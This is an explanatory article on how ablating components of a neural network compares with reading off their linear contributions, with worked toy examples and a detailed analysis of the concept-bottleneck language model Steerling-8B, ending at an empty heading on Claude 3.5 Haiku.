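# Removing one learned component to test its contribution to a model's output

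## Contributions, ablations and why they can differ

In an ablation, a researcher removes one component of a trained neural network, runs the network again on the same input, and measures how much the output changes. A component is any part that a researcher can remove separately, such as a whole layer, an attention head, a neuron, a learned concept or a piece of a weight matrix. Ablation is common in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behavior through its internal parts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) notes that the method has a close counterpart in neuroscience.

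Many networks also let us calculate a component's contribution without removing it. When the output is a sum with one term per component, each term can be read as that component's contribution. In some models, removing a component with a term of 3 lowers the output by exactly 3, but in others the output changes by a very different amount. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest terms from a 12-layer language model. The score of the predicted word fell by only 42 to 50 percent of what those components had contributed.

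### How a transformer builds its output

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as the possible next token. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. A single logit therefore has no absolute scale, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Researchers often prefer the logit margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a competing one. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the margin is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

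Every token position has a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. The vector starts as a representation of the token alone. Each layer then adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each component "reads" from the stream through one linear map and "writes" to it through another, and what it writes stays there unless a later component subtracts it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into logits.

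An attention head carries information between token positions. At each position, the head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, applies a linear map to the vectors at those positions, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream. It computes the weights by comparing vectors in the stream, so they change when the outputs of earlier components change. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs add. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

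A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons, of which GPT-2 small has 3,072 per layer. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. A ReLU neuron can therefore be inactive on a given input but become active when something earlier in the network changes.

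The model also rescales the stream vector to a standard size before each layer and again before the unembedding. This step is called layer normalization, and its scale factor depends on everything in the stream at that point.

### Reading contributions off the sum

A linear decomposition writes an output, or a vector inside the model, as a sum of one term per component plus any remainder. A component's term is its contribution. For logits the decomposition follows from two facts: the final stream vector is a sum of everything the components wrote, and the unembedding is linear. Applying the unembedding to the whole sum gives the same result as applying it to each piece and adding up. If component j wrote the vector oⱼ, if u is the column of the unembedding matrix for the token of interest, and if σ is the scale factor of the final normalization, then

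logit = (o₁·u + o₂·u + … + oₙ·u) / σ

with the original token vector counted among the pieces, and the fixed weights of the normalization folded into u. The contribution of component j is oⱼ·u / σ. For a logit margin, u becomes the difference between the two tokens' columns. Researchers call this method direct logit attribution. It takes one ordinary run of the model and no intervention.

The formula is not linear as it stands, because the scale factor σ depends on all the pieces at once. McGrath and colleagues follow the usual practice of holding σ at its value from the intact run, which makes the formula exactly linear.

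The same arithmetic works at several levels of detail. A neuron's contribution is its activation times the match between its direction and u. A learned dictionary of directions can replace the neurons. Its entries, called latents, each have an activation (how strongly the latent is present) and a direction (what it adds). Contributions can be positive or negative, and they largely cancel. Across eighteen models, Oskin found that the contributions pushing against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total.

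### Taking a component out

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a value that carries none of its information about the current input, then running the rest of the model. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) formalizes this by requiring the replacement to be statistically independent of the input. Three replacements are standard.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
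- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value the component had on another input, drawn at random.

The ablation effect is the output before ablation minus the output after it. A positive effect means that the component was holding the output up. (McGrath and colleagues subtract the other way round, so their signs are reversed.)

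A component's contribution can differ from its ablation effect because other components may respond to the ablation during the second run. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a hard intervention as one that replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The inputs to those other mechanisms may still change. A head two layers later applies the same weights to a stream that lacks the ablated component's usual output, so it may write something different. The ablation effect includes all such responses, which is why many papers call it the total effect.

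### When the two numbers must agree

Suppose the output is y = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where b is a constant and no term depends on any other. Setting cᵢ to zero gives a new output y′, with y − y′ = cᵢ. The effect of ablating a component therefore equals its contribution, and the effect of ablating several equals the sum of their contributions. This result depends on the readout being linear, the other terms staying fixed, and zero being a meaningful baseline.

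A readout is linear when the measured output is the sum of the terms. Probabilities don't meet this condition. Suppose two candidate tokens have a logit margin of 4, made up of one contribution of 3 and another of 1. The leading token has a probability of 98.2 percent. Removing the smaller contribution lowers it to 95.3 percent, a loss of about 3 points. If the larger contribution is already gone, the same removal lowers the probability from 73.1 to 50 percent, a loss of about 23 points. Normalization also makes the readout nonlinear. Removing components shrinks the stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and scales up all the logits. In the original GPT-2, Oskin found that this made the ratio of measured to predicted effect negative when he used the target's raw logit. He recommends using the margin, where any shift common to all logits cancels. A change of scale still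 changes the margin, so using it reduces the problem but doesn't remove it entirely.

Ordinary transformers don't meet the requirement that other terms stay fixed when a component is removed. A head in layer 3 adds its output to the residual stream, which supplies the input to every head and neuron in later layers. In GPT-2 small, only the neurons in the last feed-forward layer are followed by just the final normalization and the unembedding.

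Whether zero is a meaningful baseline is a question of interpretation more than algebra. A component that writes 5 on every input has a contribution of 5, and zeroing it lowers the output by 5, yet it distinguishes no input from any other. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value to the model, since nothing in training makes it a neutral state. Zeroing removes both the component's average and its variation around that average on the present input, which the arithmetic in *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates. Mean ablation removes only the variation. If the replacement value is r, the additive model predicts an effect of cᵢ − r, so cᵢ alone is the wrong number to compare with the effect of a mean ablation. The replacement value can also do damage. Li and Janson call this spoofing, where later components process the inserted value as information about some other input.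 They distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information about the actual input, and a large effect may include both.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. They run the model on an input and on an altered version of it. They insert the component's altered value into the original run and record the drop in the output, then insert its original value into the altered run and record the rise. If the component's contribution and the rest of the model's add together, the drop equals the rise. Any difference is an interaction between the component and its surroundings. They prove that the difference is zero when everything downstream is affine (linear plus a constant) over the range between the runs. Otherwise, its size is at most the product of how far the component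 moved, how far its surroundings moved, and how sharply the downstream function curves.

In 99 of 129 transformers that the compiler Tracr produced from small programs, the difference stayed below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Trained language models behaved differently. On a task of completing a span of years, the rankings of GPT-2 XL's attention heads by the drop and by the rise had a rank correlation of 0.10. Compiled models are therefore a poor guide to how often additivity holds in trained ones.

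### A worked example with three components

Suppose component A writes 3 and component B writes 1. A later component, C, writes max(0, 2 − A). The model's output is the sum of all three. In the intact model, C writes 0, so the output is 4, and A's contribution is 3. All ablations here set a component's output to zero.

| Intervention | A | B | C | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | |
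| Ablate A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Ablate B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Ablate C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Ablate A and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Ablate A, with C frozen at its intact value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

B's contribution and ablation effect are both 1, because no other component reads from B. A's contribution is 3, but its ablation effect is 1, because removing A takes away 3 and causes C to add 2 more than before.

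The last row gives the direct effect, the part of an ablation effect that reaches the output without passing through later components. To measure it, a researcher ablates the component while holding every later component at its intact value. For A the direct effect is 3, the same as its contribution. McGrath and colleagues show that in transformers generally, direct logit attribution equals the direct effect under zero ablation with a frozen normalization factor. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits as W(a + R(a)), where a is what a head wrote, W is the unembedding, and R(a) is everything else in the final stream, including whatever later layers computed from a. Zeroing the head changes the logits by Wa, the direct effect, plus W(R(a) − R(0)), the response of the later layers. Direct logit attribution measures only Wa.

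Compensation, which the literature mostly calls self-repair, is the direct effect minus the ablation effect, here 3 − 1 = 2. It can be negative. If C copied A, the intact output would be 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, and ablating A would leave 1. The ablation effect would then be 6, twice A's contribution, and compensation would be 3 − 6 = −3. A component early in a network may have a contribution near zero and a large ablation effect, because all its influence runs through later layers that use its output.

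Compensation can occur without a backup component switching on. If C instead always writes minus two thirds of A, the intact output is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, and ablating A leaves 1. The direct effect is again 3, the ablation effect 1 and compensation 2, but here C has only stopped subtracting. McGrath and colleagues call this pattern erasure and distinguish it from a true backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair can come from components that already oppose the ablated one in the intact model. Ablating C alone distinguishes the two toy cases, because it has no effect when C is a backup and raises the output by 2 when C is an opponent.

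The example also shows how gradient attribution, a faster alternative to ablation, can misestimate an effect. Ablating components one at a time takes one run per component, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Gradient attribution estimates every effect at once by multiplying the slope of the output at the intact activation by the size of the planned change. For A the slope is 1, since C is flat at zero when A writes 3, so the estimate is 1 × 3 = 3, but the measured effect is 1. The output falls with A only until A reaches 2. Below 2, C replaces every unit that A loses and the output stays constant, which the slope at 3 doesn't reflect.

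### Ablating several components at once

Ablating A alone lowers the output by 1, and ablating C alone doesn't change it. If these effects were additive, ablating both would lower the output by 1, but it actually falls by 3. The difference of 2 is the interaction of the pair, which is the drop from ablating both components together minus the sum of the drops from ablating each alone. The interaction equals the compensation here because C is the only later component that responds to the ablation of A and its output goes directly into the sum, so ablating C as well removes exactly what it would have restored. When several components respond, the interaction of a single pair need not equal the whole compensation.

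Redundant components typically have a positive interaction. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) gives an early demonstration with a small network that still classified certain classes correctly after losing either of two hidden units but misclassified them after losing both. Components in a chain typically have a negative interaction. If the output were the smaller of two values, each equal to 3, removing either or both would lower it by 3, for an interaction of 3 − (3 + 3) = −3.

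The bookkeeping extends to sets of any size. Write E(S) for the effect of ablating the set S, with E equal to zero for the empty set. Give every non-empty set T an interaction term I(T), built from the effects of all its subsets with alternating signs:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) E(R), summed over all subsets R of T

For one component this is the single ablation effect. For two it is the interaction defined above. For three it is what remains of the joint effect after the single effects and the pair interactions have accounted for their share. The effect of ablating any set is then the sum of the interaction terms of all its non-empty subsets:

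E(S) = Σ I(T), summed over all non-empty subsets T of S

This is the Möbius expansion, an identity from combinatorics. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to ablation, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for replacement by values from another input. In the toy model, I(A) = 1, I(B) = 1, I(C) = 0 and I(A, C) = 2, and every other term is zero. The terms add up to 4, which matches the drop in output from 4 to 0 when all three components are ablated.

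The identity assumes nothing about how the components work, so it holds for any model. It shows how little single ablations measure, because n components give 2ⁿ − 1 terms and ablating one component at a time measures only n of them. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which give 144 first-order terms, 10,296 pairwise terms, and about 2 × 10⁴³ terms in total. Additivity is the special case in which all terms except the first-order ones are zero.

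No general rule supplies the missing interaction terms. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports the interaction between one attention head and one feed-forward layer in each of three cases from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. All three interactions were too large to neglect, and the paper found no rule that predicted their sign, though three cases is a small sample. Measuring a few pairs can still improve predictions. In *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), the separate effects of three groups of heads failed to predict the effect of removing heads from several groups at once. Adding the three pair interactions cut the average prediction error from about 0.39 to 0.24.

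Gong and colleagues also prove that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a component that does nothing. If we add to the toy model a component D that always writes zero, then in the intact model C and D have the same activation (zero), the same influence on the output per unit written, and the same ablation effect (zero). No score computed from those three quantities can distinguish them. After A is removed, ablating C has an effect of 2, while ablating D still has no effect. Gong and colleagues therefore propose measuring each candidate's effect with the suspected primary component present and again with it removed, then ranking the candidates by how much their effect grows.

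### What an ablation can claim

A successful ablation supports only the claim that the component matters to this output, in this model, on these inputs, with this replacement value. Kramár and colleagues include such limits in their definition, which averages the effect over a stated distribution of inputs and uses a stated measure of behavior. Changing the inputs can completely change the result. In the toy model, A's ablation effect is 3 on an input where A writes 5, 1 where it writes 3, and 0 wherever it writes 2 or less, even though A's contribution is positive on all these inputs. An average over such inputs does not show the effect on any one of them, and effects with opposite signs may cancel out.

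Even so, an ablation result supports a stronger claim than a correlation does. A researcher could observe that a neuron is active on every French sentence and inactive on every English one, but only an intervention can test whether anything later in the network uses it. It is safer to infer dependence from a changed output than irrelevance from an unchanged one. If ablating the neuron changes the output, the output depended on its value, with spoofing as the main rival explanation. If nothing changes, the neuron may be irrelevant, it may resemble C, or another component may have compensated for it.

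Ablation tests whether the output survives without the component, which is a kind of necessity. Testing sufficiency, or whether the component can produce the output without the others, requires the reverse experiment. Oskin ran both on the same 12-layer model. To test necessity, he removed components in order of contribution until the predicted token changed, which took a median of 13 components. To test sufficiency, he searched for a small set of components that would still yield the token with every other component at that position zeroed. The median set had 8 of the 46,080 components. Eight components chosen at random never reproduced the token in 115 predictions, and the eight with the largest contributions did so in only 7 percent of them, so a high contribution is a poor guide to sufficiency. When he repeated the search from a random starting point, about a fifth of the pairs of successful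 sets had no member in common, so a component can belong to a sufficient set without being necessary for the output.

An ablation also doesn't confirm that a component's label is correct. Suppose a latent is labeled "French" and zeroing it lowers the logit of a French word. This shows that the latent affects that logit, but the result could be the same if the latent responded to any Romance language or to accented letters. Testing the label requires checking when the component is active and what it promotes across many inputs. Oskin asks for labels to be verified against the model's behavior, because the direction a neuron writes, taken alone, narrowed down what the neuron promoted only to a seventh of the vocabulary.

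The wider standard is faithfulness, which is how well an explanation's predictions about interventions match what the model does under them. One explanation of the toy model is that the output is A plus B. This correctly predicts the intact output of 4 and the effect of ablating B or C, but it predicts an output of 1 after ablating A, when the model gives 3. A second explanation is that the output is A plus B plus C, where C writes the amount, if any, by which A falls short of 2. This is right in every row of the table, including the rows where C is ablated or frozen and so adds nothing.

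## Steerling-8B: a language model whose output is a sum of concepts

Some researchers design language models whose output is a sum of readable parts. A part's contribution can then match the effect of ablating it by construction, because the designer controls whether the readout is linear and whether the other terms stay fixed. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Guide Labs released in February 2026, uses named concepts as the parts. Backpack models, which are older and smaller, use the same idea in a simpler form.

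### Backpack models

In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) gave every word in the vocabulary 16 fixed vectors called sense vectors. During training, these specialize in different aspects of how the word predicts other words. One sense of "science" raises the scores of "fiction" and "literacy", and another raises those of "replication" and "citation". To predict the next word, the model scales each sense vector of every word so far by a non-negative weight and adds them up, and a linear map turns the total into logits. A sense vector's contribution to a logit is therefore its weight times a fixed number.

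An ordinary transformer computes the weights from the whole context, so the weight on each sense vector of "science" depends on the sentence, but the vectors themselves never change. The transformer doesn't take the sense vectors as input, so setting one to zero leaves every weight unchanged, and each logit falls by exactly what that vector contributed.

Hewitt and colleagues used this property to reduce gender bias. They noticed that sense 10 of many profession nouns, such as "nurse" and "CEO", favored the stereotyped pronoun. On prompts like "My CEO said that", they divided the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the smaller and averaged the ratios, so an unbiased model would score 1. The Backpack's score fell from 4.34 to 2.88 when they set sense 10 of the profession word to zero, and to 2.16 when they chose the best fraction to remove for each profession. The logarithm of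 each ratio is the difference between the two pronouns' logits, so removing sense 10 must have changed that difference on each prompt by exactly the amount sense 10 contributed. The bias that remained after complete removal came from other terms in the sum.

Hewitt and colleagues believe that no architecture is inherently interpretable, including Backpacks. The sum shows exactly how sense 10 affects every logit, but the researchers still had to infer from its top-scoring words that it was related to gender.

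### From hidden vector to logits

Steerling-8B's parts are named before training. The approach comes from concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-labeled concepts and then compute the answer from them. For example, a bird classifier might predict wing color and beak shape before it predicts the species. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) labeled over a trillion tokens of training text with 33,732 concepts and trained Steerling on that text, as described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

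Steerling is a diffusion language model, which means that it learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. At each position, a 32-layer transformer produces a final vector h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would multiply h by the unembedding to get logits. Steerling inserts a concept module between the two:

1. A small network reads h and gives each known concept i an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1.
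2. A second network gives activations uⱼ to 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels and which the model learns on its own.
3. Every concept has a learned embedding (Kᵢ or Uⱼ), a vector of the same length as h. The module adds up the embeddings, scaled by their activations, to get k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ and û = Σ uⱼUⱼ.
4. The residual ε = h − k̂ − û holds whatever the two sums miss. (It is unrelated to the residual stream.)
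5. The unembedding multiplies the total, h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

If W_y is the row of the unembedding for token y, the logit of y is

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

and known concept i contributes kᵢKᵢ·W_y. Only a matrix multiplication separates the three sums from the logits, so there is no normalization factor to hold fixed, as there is in direct logit attribution. After a second stage of training, which the team calls mid-training, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones enter the sums. Each logit then has at most 160 concept terms plus the residual's.

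### Removing one concept

Suppose a concept for landlord and tenant law has an activation of 0.8, and its embedding's alignment with the token "landlord", Kᵢ·W_y, is 2.5. The concept contributes 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 to that token's logit. Setting the activation to zero while leaving every other term unchanged lowers the logit by 2.0.

The removal also changes the logits of other tokens, each according to its own alignment. The table uses invented numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens.

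| Token | Alignment | Contribution | Intact logit | Concept removed | 2.0 subtracted from every logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| landlord | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 (57.6%) | 3.0 (18.4%) | 3.0 (57.6%) |
| tenant | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 (21.2%) | 2.0 (6.8%) | 2.0 (21.2%) |
| install | −0.5 | −0.4 | 4.0 (21.2%) | 4.4 (74.8%) | 2.0 (21.2%) |

The logit of "landlord" falls by 2.0 in both of the last two columns, but its probability falls only when the concept is removed. Subtracting 2.0 from every logit multiplies each exponential in the softmax by e⁻², and the factor cancels. The change in probability therefore depends on what the concept contributes to the competing tokens as well as to "landlord". Here, removing the concept doesn't change the relative probability of "landlord" and "tenant", because their logits differ by 1.0 with or without it.

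The module keeps only the 32 strongest known concepts. If a researcher zeroes the activation before this selection, the concept ranked 33rd is selected instead, and the logit falls by 2.0 minus that concept's contribution. To get a drop of exactly 2.0, the researcher has to zero the activation after the selection.

### The residual can restore what was removed

Because subtraction defines the residual, the three parts add up to h whatever the concepts are:

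h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

Madsen and colleagues state this identity themselves. If someone replaced all 134,928 concept embeddings with random vectors, ε would absorb the difference and every logit would stay the same. In an ordinary run, Steerling gives the same logits as its transformer would with the concept module deleted. The contributions would therefore add up to the logit even if the concepts were the wrong parts to divide it into. Random dictionaries can even pass some causal tests, as a later section describes. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* argues that separating entangled representations after training faces an "irreducible ambiguity" without strong assumptions. The algebra of Steerling's sum leaves the same ambiguity, which only training can narrow.

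The effect of removing a concept depends on when the residual is computed. Suppose first that ε keeps its value from the intact run. Then h̄ becomes h − kᵢKᵢ, and the logit in the example falls by 2.0, which matches the contribution. Now suppose that the program computes ε again after the edit:

ε′ = h − (k̂ − kᵢKᵢ) − û = ε + kᵢKᵢ

The new residual contains exactly what the edit removed, so h̄ still equals h and no logit changes. The direct effect is 2.0, the ablation effect is 0, and the compensation is 2.0. Researchers who report an ablation in Steerling need to say which of the two procedures they used, because the definition of ε fits both, depending on whether the edit comes before or after the subtraction. Madsen and colleagues' claim that an additive bottleneck gives exact agreement between attribution and intervention is true of Steerling only with the residual fixed.

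An early objection from outside the company came from simulus, a LessWrong commenter, who suspected in *simulus shortform* that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the named concepts having any causal effect. The suspicion is correct when the residual is recomputed, though for a different reason than the comment gives. When the residual is held fixed, a concept does have an effect, and anyone can calculate it in advance.

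Several parts of the training counteract this. Whenever the module uses its own activations and the full residual, the concept embeddings cancel out of the prediction, so the language-modeling loss can't train them. Dropout prevents this cancellation by setting random parts of ε to zero, at a rate of 10 percent in pretraining and 30 percent in mid-training. The prediction then depends on how well the concept sums make up for the missing parts. A reconstruction loss also trains the discovered concepts to match whatever the known concepts leave out, which pushes ε toward zero.

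*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design that had no residual, in which only k̂ + û reached the unembedding. Random embeddings would ruin such a model's predictions, and nothing in it could restore a removed concept, so contribution and ablation effect agree without any further choice. The paper reports accuracy close to that of ordinary models across three model sizes in each of two families.

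Madsen and colleagues later trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters with and without the residual. Without it, validation loss was higher throughout, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, leveled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, where guessing would score 0.25. They kept the residual. These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier report, although the training setups differed. Part of the gap may arise because the newer model saves memory by storing the discovered concepts' embeddings as a product of two small matrices, which confines û to 256 of its 2,304 dimensions. Without a residual, the known concepts have to cover the remaining dimensions.

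### How much of the output comes from concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, reports that over 84 percent of the token-level contribution on held-out text comes from the concept module. Madsen and colleagues give 85.1 percent after pretraining, 87.6 percent after mid-training and 89.3 percent after instruction tuning. They define the measure as a ratio of absolute values, which they average over predictions:

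(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The absolute values prevent positive and negative terms from canceling, but they also mean that the percentage isn't a share of the logit. Suppose the known concepts contribute 6, the discovered concepts −5 and the residual 1. The logit is 2, and removing the residual would halve it, yet the measure gives 11/12, or 92 percent. The measure also counts known and discovered concepts together, so it can be high even when most of the output comes from concepts that nobody has labeled. Because it uses raw logits, it counts a residual that raises every token's logit equally, even though this has no effect on the probabilities. It also gives little weight to a small residual term that decides between two close candidates. Guide Labs describes the residual in its software package as a "small correction term", but 11 to 15 percent fits that description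 only if these limitations don't matter much.

Removing the residual from the trained model is a better test because it measures what the model does without the residual. Guide Labs did this on several benchmarks and found only a small effect. Dropout had already exposed the model to partly missing residuals, so the edit was not entirely unlike its training conditions. But multiple-choice benchmarks can miss changes in the logits, because the result changes only if a different answer scores highest. The small effect suggests that the concepts together are nearly sufficient for these tasks, but removing the whole residual doesn't test the contribution of any one concept.

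Removing the residual from a trained model does little harm, but training without one does a lot, possibly because the residual matters most early in training, when the concept activations are still unreliable. The two results also come from models of different sizes.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues set out five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable. The attributed parts must belong to the computation that produces the output, their labels must describe them accurately, and the parts together must account for enough of the prediction. The other two, agreement and validity, concern interventions.

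Agreement compares two changes in a logit. The predicted change Δ̂ℓ_y comes from the attribution alone, before anyone runs the edited model, and the observed change Δℓ_y comes from running it. The condition is

|Δℓ_y − Δ̂ℓ_y| ≤ ξ

for some stated tolerance ξ. In the landlord example the predicted change is −2.0. With the residual fixed, the observed change is also −2.0 and the error is zero. With the residual recomputed, the observed change is 0 and the error is 2.0, as large as the contribution itself.

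Removing a component is a valid test only if the model was trained to handle the edited state. For a concept, this means the activation must stay within the range that occurred in training. Zero is well within that range, because only 32 of the 33,732 known concepts enter each sum and nearly all of them are therefore already at zero at any given token. This makes zero a more natural baseline here than for an attention head in an ordinary transformer. Setting a concept to zero can still create an unusual combination, such as a sentence about a rental deposit with the landlord concept switched off. But only the unembedding follows, so there is no later layer that could process the edited vector incorrectly.

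Edits made earlier in the network are riskier, as the team found after pretraining. They tried to steer the model toward a concept by adding the concept's embedding to the hidden vectors in later layers. This worked poorly for less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active in the concept module at any injection strength. Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model could not respond to these injections because it had not been trained on them, so they added four short phases of training on injected concepts.

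The average score for how strongly the generated text expressed the target concept rose from 1.07 after pretraining to 1.25 after mid-training, out of a possible 2. The injection phases account for little of that rise. In a smaller comparison of mid-training runs, adding them raised the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24, but raised text quality from 0.99 to 1.14. Because these phases trained the model only on adding a concept, at a strength of 1, they are weaker support for the validity of subtracting one.

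### Why suppression takes two edits

The simplest way to suppress a concept is to zero its contribution in the concept module. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, calls this a bottleneck intervention and illustrates it with a prompt about a landlord who won't return a deposit. Madsen and colleagues' more elaborate method edits both the hidden vectors and the logits.

For the first edit, the program subtracts a multiple of the concept's direction from the hidden vector at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onward. The edit starts this far before the output because a topic can affect the output by several routes. After the landlord concept is zeroed, related known concepts, discovered concepts and the residual can still promote the same words. Changing h can weaken all of them. Recomputing the residual doesn't undo the edit, since the three parts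 always add up to the changed h. But the layers between the edit and the output respond to the change, so the concept's contribution no longer predicts the result.

The second edit subtracts the concept's alignment with each token from that token's logit. If e is the concept's embedding scaled to length 1 and s is the chosen strength, plain subtraction replaces ℓ_v with ℓ_v − s(W_v·e). Tokens with a positive alignment lose score, as intended. For a token with a negative alignment, subtracting a negative number raises the logit. Madsen and colleagues found that plain subtraction of a concept for academic and commercial publishing promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They therefore pass the alignment through a ReLU first:

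ℓ_v − s · max(0, W_v·e)

For the token "install" in the table, removing the landlord concept without the gate raises the logit from 4.0 to 4.4, because the concept had been lowering it. A gated subtraction of the same strength leaves the logit at 4.0. The token's probability still rises from 21.2 to 66.5 percent, because the softmax redistributes the probability that "landlord" and "tenant" lose. Without the gate, it would rise to 74.8 percent.

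Plain subtraction is exact ablation when s equals the concept's activation times the length of its embedding. The promotion of unrelated tokens is therefore part of the concept's real effect, and a faithful ablation has to include it. The gate may well produce better text, but a gated edit is not an ablation, and the contributions predict its effect only for tokens that the concept favors.

There is little evidence that suppression works as intended. Nguyen scored 2,000 generated samples, but the scores only measure the effect of adding concepts. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that concept control cut the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful response from 80 to 29 percent. However, the method combined suppression with copying the concept activations of the reply "I cannot help with that" onto the prompt. The copying could account for much of the improvement,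 so the figure doesn't show the effect of removing harmful concepts alone.

### When a concept carries more than its label

An ablation can mislead when the concept's label is incomplete, even if its effect is predicted perfectly. A concept labeled "sports" might also carry information about gender, which is called concept leakage. Suppose its activation tends to be 0.8 in text about men's sports and 0.6 in text about women's. Both values count as "sports is present", but if the embedding slightly favors "he" over "she", the higher activation favors "he" more. Removing the concept changes the pronoun logits by exactly the amount its contributions predict, but someone who reads only the label would conclude that the model uses the topic of sports to choose pronouns. Madsen and colleagues use the same pairing of sports and gender to distinguish causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness,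 and this concept has only the first.

Leakage is likely because the language-modeling loss rewards any information that improves the prediction, whether or not the label covers it. The labels also constrain the activations only loosely. A label records that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk of text, and the training combines the activations over the chunk's masked tokens into a single probability:

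P = 1 − Π (1 − kₜ), with the product taken over the masked tokens t

If one token has an activation of 0.99, P is at least 0.99 whatever the other activations are. If the concept is present, the label then barely constrains those other activations, so they can carry other information.

The team's main defense against hidden information in the concept activations is to replace them with the correct labels during part of training, which is called teacher forcing. Each label is only 0 or 1, so the unembedding learns to work without anything extra. The share of activations replaced started at 100 percent and fell to 50 percent during pretraining. To test the effect of teacher forcing, Madsen and colleagues trained another model in which the share fell to zero. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's highest-scoring tokens matched its label. The average was about 3.7 when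 the share stopped at 50 percent and about 2.6 when it fell to zero, with no difference in capability.

This is good evidence that teacher forcing keeps the embeddings close to their labels, but it only indirectly addresses leakage. The rating is based on which tokens an embedding promotes, whereas information can leak through the size of the activation. Guide Labs also reports that Steerling detects known concepts in held-out text with an AUC of 96.2 percent, which is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. The sports concept in the example could do equally well despite leakage, since activations of 0.8 and 0.6 would both rank above those for text unrelated to sports. A direct test would hold the labeled concept constant and check whether the activation still predicts something else, such as gender.

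The defense was also temporary. The share of replacements fell gradually from 50 percent to zero during mid-training and stayed at zero during instruction tuning, because no labels are available when people use the model. The token ratings held steady at 3.73 after pretraining, 3.77 after mid-training and 3.81 after instruction tuning. But once the share reached zero, only the loose chunk-level loss still linked the activations to their labels.

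Information covered by a label can also sit outside the labeled concept. Madsen and colleagues discourage this by penalizing linear dependence between the known and discovered sums. The measured dependence fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in mid-training but rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning. If a discovered concept duplicates part of the landlord concept, removing the landlord concept still lowers the logit of "landlord" by the predicted 2.0, but the text may remain about landlords because the duplicate continues to promote the same words.

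### Removing a concept while the model writes

All the exact results so far hold for a single run of the model on a fixed, partly masked text. To generate text, Steerling starts from a block of 64 masked positions, runs the network, fills in the position where its prediction is most confident, and runs the network again on the result. If removing the landlord concept causes "install" to appear in place of "landlord", the next run has "install" in its input. This changes the hidden vectors, and so every concept's activation and contribution. The removal can also make generation diverge before any word differs, because it changes the model's confidence and so can change which position the model fills first.

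The reported attributions may not predict what happens when a user removes a concept throughout generation. Madsen and colleagues attribute a chunk of output to a concept by adding up the concept's contributions over the chunk's tokens. That total describes text the model wrote with the concept present. Without the concept, the model may write different tokens, for which the total was never calculated. Checking the contributions requires keeping the text fixed and comparing logits at each position. A separate experiment that lets the text change would measure how much the concept matters to the finished passage, which is closer to what someone who wants to suppress the concept cares about.

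## Claude 3.5 Haiku: a graph made linear by freezing attention and normalization

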